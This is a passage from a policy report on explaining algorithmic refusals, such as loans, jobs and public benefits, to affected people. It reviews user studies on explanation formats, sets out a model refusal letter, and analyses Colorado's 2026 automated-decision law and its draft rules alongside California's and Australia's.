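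| Thought they had enough information | 62% | 74% | 75% | 78% |

People who saw the decision rule felt better informed than those who saw only the data, but they let more wrong refusals stand. Belton and colleagues suggest that these participants checked whether the algorithm had followed its rule, but not whether the rule made sense. An applicant who received the whole loan formula might do the same, confirming that the score is 300 without asking why each recent credit application lowers it by 15 points.

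The experiment counted a refusal as wrong if it conflicted with the researchers' own prediction of who would miss a payment, but a lender could reasonably refuse someone with a recent debt in collection. Some participants may have accepted such refusals as the lender's policy. The experiment also had no group without an explanation, so the results don't show that people would do better without one.

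Seeing the factors used helped people identify the most important one. About 85% of those who saw them could do so, compared with 67% of those who saw all the data. But only 46% of those who saw all the data understood that the algorithm's role was to flag risky applicants for a person to review, and this fell to 34% among those who saw the rule. An applicant who doesn't realise that a person reviews the case may not think to ask that person to reconsider.

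### More control without more understanding

Huang and Grote's proposal to let people ask a model their own questions assumes that people would learn from the answers. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, tested a related idea in Karlsruhe on 64 students of technical subjects. The students had 30 minutes to work out which of five inputs, labelled A to E, affected a yes-or-no result, and could request as many counterfactual explanations as they liked. One group used fixed settings, another used settings that software varied at random, and the third chose which inputs the counterfactuals should change.

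| Average result | Fixed settings | Random settings | User control |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cases and sets of counterfactuals viewed | 63 | 99 | 124 |
| Score on a test of understanding (out of 10) | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Self-rated understanding (out of 7) | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

The students with control explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings, but they didn't understand the model any better. They also found the task more frustrating and mentally demanding. Satisfaction was similar in all three groups. The students with fixed settings rated their own understanding highest, although they did no better on the test than those with random settings.

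The study had only about 21 students in each group, so it could have missed a modest benefit. It is also weak evidence against Huang and Grote's proposal, because the students had to work out a whole model from meaningless letters. A refused applicant can ask about one decision and knows which facts are suspicious.

Some earlier studies did find benefits. Kölmel and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which interactive explanations helped people understand an algorithm that assessed student applications but took longer to use. In a loan scenario that Bove and colleagues tested in 2023, people understood more when they could explore several counterfactuals instead of one. Kölmel and colleagues warn that participants with interactive tools have often also received more information, which may explain part of the benefit.

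Counterfactuals can be harder to understand than a list of factors. In the loan task in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants who received counterfactuals understood their explanations less well than those who received feature-based explanations.

### Acting on a refusal

*Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) tested whether people could use a refusal letter to succeed next time. Participants played career counsellors for students an employer had turned down for an internship. They chose courses for each student to take before reapplying, aiming for acceptance in as few semesters as possible. The letter contained either a counterfactual or a plain list of the main reasons, much like an American credit notice.

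Both kinds of letter led to similar acceptance rates. But when the courses named in the counterfactual didn't fit the college timetable, participants who followed it got their students accepted later than those who had the plain list. The same could happen with a loan. A lender might tell a parent that earning $10,000 more would have been enough, without knowing that childcare rules out extra shifts. With a list of reasons, the parent might see that using less of an existing credit limit would also help.

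Adding the relative importance of each reason didn't improve the results. Giving two counterfactuals raised the acceptance rate, but when the timetable was awkward, students were still accepted later than with the plain list. Participants liked the plain list least in every experiment, even though it matched or beat the alternatives on several measures. A lender that chose its letter by customer preference could therefore pick a less useful one.

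*Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) shows another limit of asking people which explanations they prefer. Participants chose which of two messages to a refused loan applicant they found more useful. Both messages said that she would have been refused even a much smaller loan, and one added "because your Age is 57". According to the paper's subtitle, people prefer the more detailed explanations. But the added words could also be evidence of age discrimination, and asking which message is more useful doesn't test whether participants noticed this.

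A true reason for a decision can still be bad advice. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family whose application for American public housing failed because its assets were above the limit and it also owned a suitable home. Either fact alone was enough for a refusal. A language model's explanation mentioned only the assets, so the family would be refused again if it reduced them and reapplied.

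Arunkumar V tested 20 language models on refusals under seven sets of rules, including rules for food assistance and student aid. When a refusal had several reasons, 37% of the explanations that gave at least one true reason in full cited nothing the person could change to get approved. The strongest models did much better, and asking for every reason helped most of the others. No people took part, but the test identifies advice that would fail however well someone understood it. A refusal letter should therefore include every reason that would be enough for a refusal by itself, even if that makes the letter longer.

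### What affected people ask about

Most of these participants were imagining someone else's refusal. *Explainability and Contestability for the Responsible Use of Public Sector AI* (Schmude, 2025) describes interviews that were closer to real life. They were about a system Austria's employment service had developed to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work, and some of the 30 participants came from an employment agency in Vienna. Each participant saw slides about the system and got more information in writing, in conversation or through interactive controls. Those who got it in writing sometimes forgot it or couldn't apply it. Participants welcomed the chance to talk.

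In a second study, 24 people without technical knowledge had half an hour to ask any questions they wanted before a simulated public vote on adopting a system. Half considered the employment system and half a health wristband. All had a connection to the system they considered, for example as current or former job-seekers or as relatives of people in care. Participants who thought a system was risky mostly asked why anyone wanted to use it and what the consequences would be. Those who saw little risk asked more about how it worked.

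These interviews were about systems in general, so they don't show how people would react to being refused something themselves. But the interviews suggest that a list of factors leaves out much of what worried people want to know. In a scenario from *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), a bank tells a 67-year-old retiree that it refused her a loan because of her credit score and financial history. She still wonders whether her age or retirement was the real reason.

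### Two refusal letters

The lender in the loan example could send this letter:

> We are unable to approve your application. The main factors in our decision were:
>
> - Missed payments
> - Recent credit applications

Or it could send this one:

> We have refused your loan application. Our software gave it 300 points, and it needed 350. The software used only two facts from your application, your income of 30,000 a year and your 2 years at your address, and two from your credit report, one missed payment on a phone contract in March and 2 recent credit applications. Compared with people who narrowly passed, you lost the most points for the missed payment, followed by the recent applications. You would have passed with no missed payment and one application fewer, but removing only the missed payment would not have been enough. If any of these facts are wrong, you have 30 days to tell us and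 send any proof you have. We will correct them, recalculate your score and send you the result within a week. We also ask you to have the credit bureau correct its report. If the facts are right but you disagree with our decision, or we have missed something important, you can ask Anna Reed for a review. She can see your file and change the decision. Her direct number is below, and an adviser or friend can call her for you.

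Both letters would alert an applicant who had never missed a payment. With the second, she would also know which payment the lender meant and where the information came from.

The best evidence is for including the applicant's data in the explanation. More than 90% of participants in the FCA experiment challenged a refusal that was based on a wrong entry. Every version of the explanation showed that entry, so the experiment doesn't measure how many people would have missed the error if the entry had been left out. But an applicant can't correct an entry she hasn't seen. Participants who saw only the factors used did slightly better than those who saw all the data, possibly because they had less to read. This is a reason to list the four facts that affected the score and leave out the rest of the credit file.

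Arunkumar V's results show how a single true reason can mislead, which gives some support for listing more than one reason and warning that correcting the missed payment isn't enough. Giving the pass mark is riskier because, although it helps the applicant check the result, she may then accept 350 as correct, as many participants in the FCA experiment accepted the rule. The invitation to mention something the lender missed is meant to counter this, but the experiment didn't test such an invitation.

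The evidence that a named contact helps people is indirect. The Vienna participants welcomed conversation, and the Apple Card complaints began partly because a customer service agent couldn't explain a credit limit. A name is unlikely to help if the person who answers can't see the file or change the decision.

All four FCA explanations used simple language, so comparing them can't show how much simple language helps. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) had experts assess credit explanations against the GDPR. One sample in the paper, which didn't use simple language, classed an applicant as a bad risk if several conditions held, including "checking_account <= 0.16", a number nobody could compare with a bank statement.

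Familiar terms can mislead people too. In a separate experiment on the cost of credit, the FCA found that many people assumed a lower annual percentage rate always meant a lower total cost, although the total also depends on how long they take to repay. A lender could test its letter by giving readers a file with an error and asking them to find the error and explain what they would do next. The test should include people who read slowly and people who need a translation.

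The letter should also arrive on the day of the refusal or soon after, when the applicant is more likely to remember what she entered and the lender is more likely to still have the log and the same version of the model. Sending it quickly takes little extra work if software has already calculated the reasons.

### Explaining to an adviser, union or regulator

An alternative is to give the explanation to someone who understands such systems and can act for the affected person. In the FCA experiment, most people spotted wrong data, but only about half or fewer challenged the refusal that ignored relevant facts. An adviser who sees many refusals might recognise such omissions and might make better use of the decision rule. The experiment didn't include advisers, so this is only a plausible guess.

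Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026), in *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, worked with social counsellors to design a tool for understanding and contesting the results of a welfare fraud detection system. The counsellors cared most about information on the procedure and ways to explore the system's predictions. They wanted short, easily understood explanations that took account of how upsetting the information could be for clients. The explanations helped counsellors find grounds for a challenge and talk to their clients. Being able to ask questions in conversation made the tool more flexible. This is good evidence of what counsellors need, but a design study can't show whether their clients would win more cases.

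Unions and regulators can also compare many people's results, as the Uber drivers did by pooling their data. They can therefore discover more easily than a single applicant that a model underrates people with career breaks. Regulators can also examine trade secrets in confidence.

Explanations can also help the people who make the decisions. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 online participants made parole decisions alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus information about the AI's bias. The information about bias made their decisions fairer. But the participants were only role-playing, and the researchers generated the bias figures at random. A real system would first need a reliable way to measure its own bias.

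The affected person should still get an explanation. An adviser can't know that a record of a missed payment is wrong unless the client sees it and objects. Many people will never contact an adviser, and a regulator that finds a fault in a model may take years to act and may not reopen individual cases. It would be better to send the applicant the facts, the main reasons and a way to get a review, and let an adviser of her choice obtain the decision rule and test results in confidence. Advisers would need training to use these documents and funding for the time it takes to read them.

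Some people will ask a chatbot instead. The FCA reports that 16% of consumers use AI for their personal finances, mainly to summarise, explain and compare information. A chatbot could translate a refusal letter or help write a request for a review at any hour. A sensible question to ask it is whether following the letter's advice would lead to approval. Arunkumar V found that a strong language model could detect bad advice when asked this, while models that only checked whether the reasons were true usually missed it. But applicants can't find out what is in the lender's file from a chatbot that has only the first letter.

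## Colorado's move from impact assessments to notices

In 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law, according to Byte Back (2026), a legal blog. The law required companies to check their systems for discrimination and to tell people about decisions. In May 2026, before the law had taken effect, Colorado replaced it with one that keeps most of the duties to inform people but drops the discrimination checks.

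### The two laws

The 2024 act, SB 24-205, was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many people in the technology industry expected the act to drive companies away from the state. xAI sued in April, and a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, which had broad support from both parties (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*).

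The new law applies from 1 January 2027 to decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. For jobs, it covers only work that could make someone an employee, so it wouldn't usually help self-employed drivers like those who sued Uber. The table compares the 2024 act with the final text of the new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*.

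| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | None |
| Risk programme and impact assessments | Deployers need both, with a new assessment at least once a year | None |
| What the developer gives the deployer | Uses, limits, a summary of the training data, and how it tested for accuracy and discrimination | Uses, known limits, categories of training data, and instructions for use and human review |
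| Records | Deployers keep assessments for three years after they last use the system | Both keep proof of compliance for at least three years |
| Notice before use | Yes | Yes, though a prominent public notice is enough |
| After an adverse decision | Main reasons, the system's contribution, and the type and source of the data | Within 30 days, a plain description of the decision and the system's role, and how to find out more |
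| Correction of data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | Where technically feasible | Where commercially reasonable |

An impact assessment would have covered a system's purpose, data and performance, the risk of discrimination, and what the deployer was doing to address that risk. It was the nearest American equivalent of the EU's technical file, except that the deployer would have had to write it. The lender in the loan example would have had to check whether its formula refused too many older women, and the attorney general could have demanded the answer. A deployer that discovered discrimination would also have had to report it to the attorney general within 90 days.

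The new law improves some records by requiring developers to tell deployers about important updates and keep version numbers and change logs. Deployers' own records "may include" version numbers but need not, so an employer could still be unable to establish which version rejected an applicant.

### When software "materially influences" a decision

A company must provide the notice and the letter only if its software "materially influences" the decision. This means the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. Tools used solely to summarise, translate or organise information don't count.

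The attorney general has to write the detailed rules. In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law asked for comments on two definitions of a trivial factor (*Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, 2026). Under the first, the factor's impact has to be "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Under the second, a factor may be trivial if other, independent factors played a "significantly larger role". According to Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), the department chose the second definition in its interim draft of 6 October.

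Suppose a recruiter at the supermarket chain reads all 200 applications and looks at the software's ranking, then rejects the applicant in 43rd place mainly because she has never worked in a shop, and partly because of her rank. Under the first definition, the chain would owe her a letter because the rank made a real difference. Under the second, it could argue that it owes her no letter because her lack of experience mattered much more.

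Both versions presume that the software influenced the decision if its output was about the person affected, the decision-maker saw it or used it to screen applications, and the decision agreed with it. Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, thinks this would cover a recruiter who hires from the top of a ranked list. The employer can rebut the presumption by showing, among other things, that someone with the necessary knowledge and authority independently reviewed other substantial information. In the original example, recruiters read only the top 20 applications, so the chain could not show that anyone had done this for the applicant in 43rd place.

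This puts the burden of proof on the organisation that has the evidence, as the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did with Uber. But the employer makes the first judgement, and if it decides that the ranking was trivial, it sends no letter and the applicant may never learn that there was anything to dispute.

### What the letter must explain

The new law doesn't mention the reasons for a decision, which the 2024 act required. The August draft restored them. Under the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the letter would have to:

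- give the principal reasons, and not just refer to "internal standards"
- explain any inference behind those reasons and the data it came from
- disclose the person's score, if the score was one of the reasons
- name any fact that led to an automatic refusal
- list any missing information that caused the refusal
- describe the part that human reviewers played

In one of the draft's examples, a landlord charges a tenant a deposit of two months' rent instead of one. The landlord's letter has to say that software gave the tenant a risk score of 82 out of 100 for future property damage, based on rental history and credit score. Few tenants would guess that a landlord had made such a prediction. Other examples are much vaguer. The draft accepts "health condition information" as a specific reason, although someone whose file wrongly lists an illness couldn't tell which illness the company meant.

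A company would break the rules if it couldn't accurately explain the principal reasons. The CFPB took the same position on complex credit models in 2022, in guidance it later withdrew. Colorado would extend that position to jobs, housing and the other areas the law covers. Fisher Phillips warns employers that they won't be able to use a tool if its vendor can't supply the reasons for individual results.

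Colorado's law requires developers to give deployers, such as employers, the information they reasonably need for their letters. The EU AI Act has no matching duty for requests under Article 86. The August draft would also require a company that builds another developer's system into its own product to pass on the original documentation. Lenders could keep using their federal refusal notices if they added the information Colorado requires about the software and the applicant's rights.

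Developers and deployers don't have to disclose trade secrets. A developer that withholds information must tell the deployer, and a deployer that withholds information must tell the affected person. The August draft would also make the developer cite its legal basis and find another way to provide enough information. A refused applicant would know that the letter left something out, but the company would decide what counts as a trade secret. In the EU, a regulator or court makes that decision. Colorado's attorney general could challenge a company's claim, but the applicant can't sue under the law.

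### Correction and human review

People can ask for the data behind a decision and have factual errors corrected, but they can't demand changes to opinions, predictions or scores. Under the August draft, if the company got a disputed fact from someone else and has no documents to support it, the person's word is enough to establish that it is wrong. The person can then have the company repeat the decision with the correct data, so the loan applicant whose file contained a namesake's debts would pass.

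Human review is less certain because companies must offer it only as far as it is "commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the training and authority to change the decision, must consider the original evidence and mustn't default to the software's result. Under the August draft, the reviewer also should be independent of the first decision-maker where feasible, can't use decision-making software for the review and must give specific reasons within 45 days. Review is presumed commercially reasonable if the decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic need such as housing.

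Yet one of the draft's examples requires very little review. When a shop refuses a customer a credit card, the reviewer only has to check that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the limit. For the loan applicant, this would mean confirming that 300 is less than 350, the kind of check that some participants in the FCA experiment seem to have made. Such a review can find software faults, but it doesn't test whether the rule itself is sound.

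### The objections

The department received comments until a public hearing on 26 October, where businesses from banking, technology and other industries asked for changes (Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*). Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the date the first duties take effect. The department replied to earlier requests that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw points out that this reply doesn't bind the department later. The law offers more protection, since until 2030 companies usually get 60 days to correct a violation if the attorney general thinks correction is possible.

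Crenshaw also argues that the presumption of influence confuses correlation with causation, because a careful recruiter will often agree with accurate software. This is true, but the employer can rebut the presumption with evidence of the recruiter's own work. Without the presumption, a rejected applicant would depend entirely on the employer's account.

A third request, to exclude tools that apply fixed rules set by people, such as eligibility cut-offs, would do more harm. The Chamber argues that these tools have no discretion. But a rule that automatically refuses anyone with a missed payment affects the applicant as much as a machine-learning model would, and a wrong entry in the file is just as damaging. The lack of discretion could be a reason to cover such rules, since the tool can't make an exception for someone with a good explanation.

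The dispute over data sources is more balanced. The interim draft requires companies to name each source, while the Chamber would let them say "consumer reporting agencies" or "public records". An applicant can't correct an error at its source without knowing which agency to contact. But to comply, a deployer would also have to know where its suppliers' suppliers got their data. The Chamber's objection to that is stronger, because a small employer may have no way to find out.

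The Chamber also fears that competitors could work out a model from the scores that companies disclose. The five loan applicants managed this only by pooling their scores.

Before the first draft, CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, raised a narrower problem. It didn't want software to count as influencing any individual's work if, for example, it predicts that a shop needs 40 workers on a shift but doesn't choose them. The department's presumption largely deals with this because it covers only outputs about the person concerned.

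The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) thinks the rules are too weak. It joined the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay in welcoming the rules as a positive step, but its lawyer Kara Williams told the hearing that many of them would "allow deployers to continue to avoid responsibility". The department's choice of the looser definition of a trivial factor supports this worry. The Chamber would answer that several provisions already go beyond the law, and that requiring letters even after a genuine human decision would give companies less reason to involve people. The second point has some merit, but a company that really involved people can keep a record of their work.

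The law requires the attorney general to adopt final rules by 1 January. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the department had promised a revised draft by 23 September. The October draft was about two weeks late.

### xAI's lawsuit and federal law

xAI's case was still continuing in October, Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports. It challenges the 2024 act, which the legislature has since replaced, so xAI may have to revise its claims. The April order also concerned the old act and doesn't obviously prevent the state from enforcing the new one.

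The federal government has also opposed such state laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that criticised Colorado's 2024 act and told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and on 20 November 2026 Zweifel-Keegan still expected Colorado's law to take effect on 1 January 2027 (*A view from DC*, 2026).

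### California's rules

California's rules on automated decisions, made under its consumer privacy law, take effect for existing systems on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan calls the two states' thresholds "vastly different". California covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The rules don't apply if a person understands the output, considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. The recruiter who read all 200 applications would probably meet this test, even if the ranking had enough influence to bring the chain under Colorado's law.

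Colorado's law also applies to some data that California exempts (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). California's privacy law leaves out much of the financial and credit data that federal laws cover, so many lenders' decisions fall outside its rules.

Where California's rules do apply, they give people more choice. Before a company uses the software, it must give people a notice that explains the software's purpose, how it works and what happens if they opt out. They can then opt out, unless the company lets them appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. The rules also make exceptions for hiring and allocating work, if the software works as intended and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

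In California, an affected person can also ask how the software processed their data and how the company used the result, though the state also protects trade secrets. People have to request this explanation, while Colorado's letter comes automatically, which is better for someone who doesn't know their rights. California's approach is better for someone who wants to keep software out of the decision.

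Australia requires much less. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by its privacy law must describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that software makes or substantially helps to make, and the kinds of personal information the software uses.

### Patterns that no letter shows

In the earlier subgroup example, the loan model would have wrongly refused 12 of the 50 older women who repaid. Under Colorado's new law, each of the 12 could receive a letter that truthfully mentioned her income or a missed payment, but none would learn from it that the model made far more mistakes about older women than about anyone else.

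The lender might notice the model's limitation with older women, but the new law doesn't require it to check. The developer must disclose "known" limitations, and it won't know of this one if it never tested the model on older women. A developer that tests could therefore have to disclose more than a rival that doesn't. In August the department asked whether developers should have to disclose their tests, or admit that they hadn't done any. Requiring at least the admission would cost almost nothing and would warn buyers about untested software.

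An adviser or campaign group could collect letters, as the Uber drivers pooled their data. But only people with adverse outcomes receive them, so even a large collection wouldn't show what share of older women the lender had approved. The attorney general can investigate, but companies have to keep only the records needed to show they complied with the law, which doesn't require error rates by group. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. That is very little for overseeing decisions across a whole state, even though the law will be in force for only half of that year.

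Laws against discrimination still apply. Courts can divide liability between the developer and the deployer, and neither can use a contract to shift its share to the other. A lawsuit could force the lender to hand over data on all its applicants, but someone would first have to suspect discrimination, and the letters give them little reason to.

The law firm Davis Polk describes the risk programmes and assessments as among the most controversial parts of the 2024 act. The argument for dropping the assessments is that companies would have spent a lot of money on documents of doubtful value. No one can test this, because the act never took effect, but the evidence from model cards suggests that many assessments would have lacked detail. Even an assessment that lacked detail, however, would have made someone at the lender responsible for checking.

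Colorado could have kept just that check by requiring larger deployers to compare their results for different groups once a year and send the figures to the attorney general. This would cost much less than a full risk programme. The comparison wouldn't be simple for lenders, who would often have to estimate applicants' race and sex because federal rules generally stop them from asking except for mortgages. But lenders already know their applicants' ages, and employers can often compare results by sex as well.

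California has kept assessments. Companies that use automated systems for significant decisions must assess the risks to people's privacy, and those already using such systems have until the end of 2027 to do so. These assessments are mainly about privacy and companies write them themselves, so they may also miss the older women. Still, from 2028 California's regulator can ask to see them, while Colorado's attorney general will have to ask companies for figures they may never have worked out.
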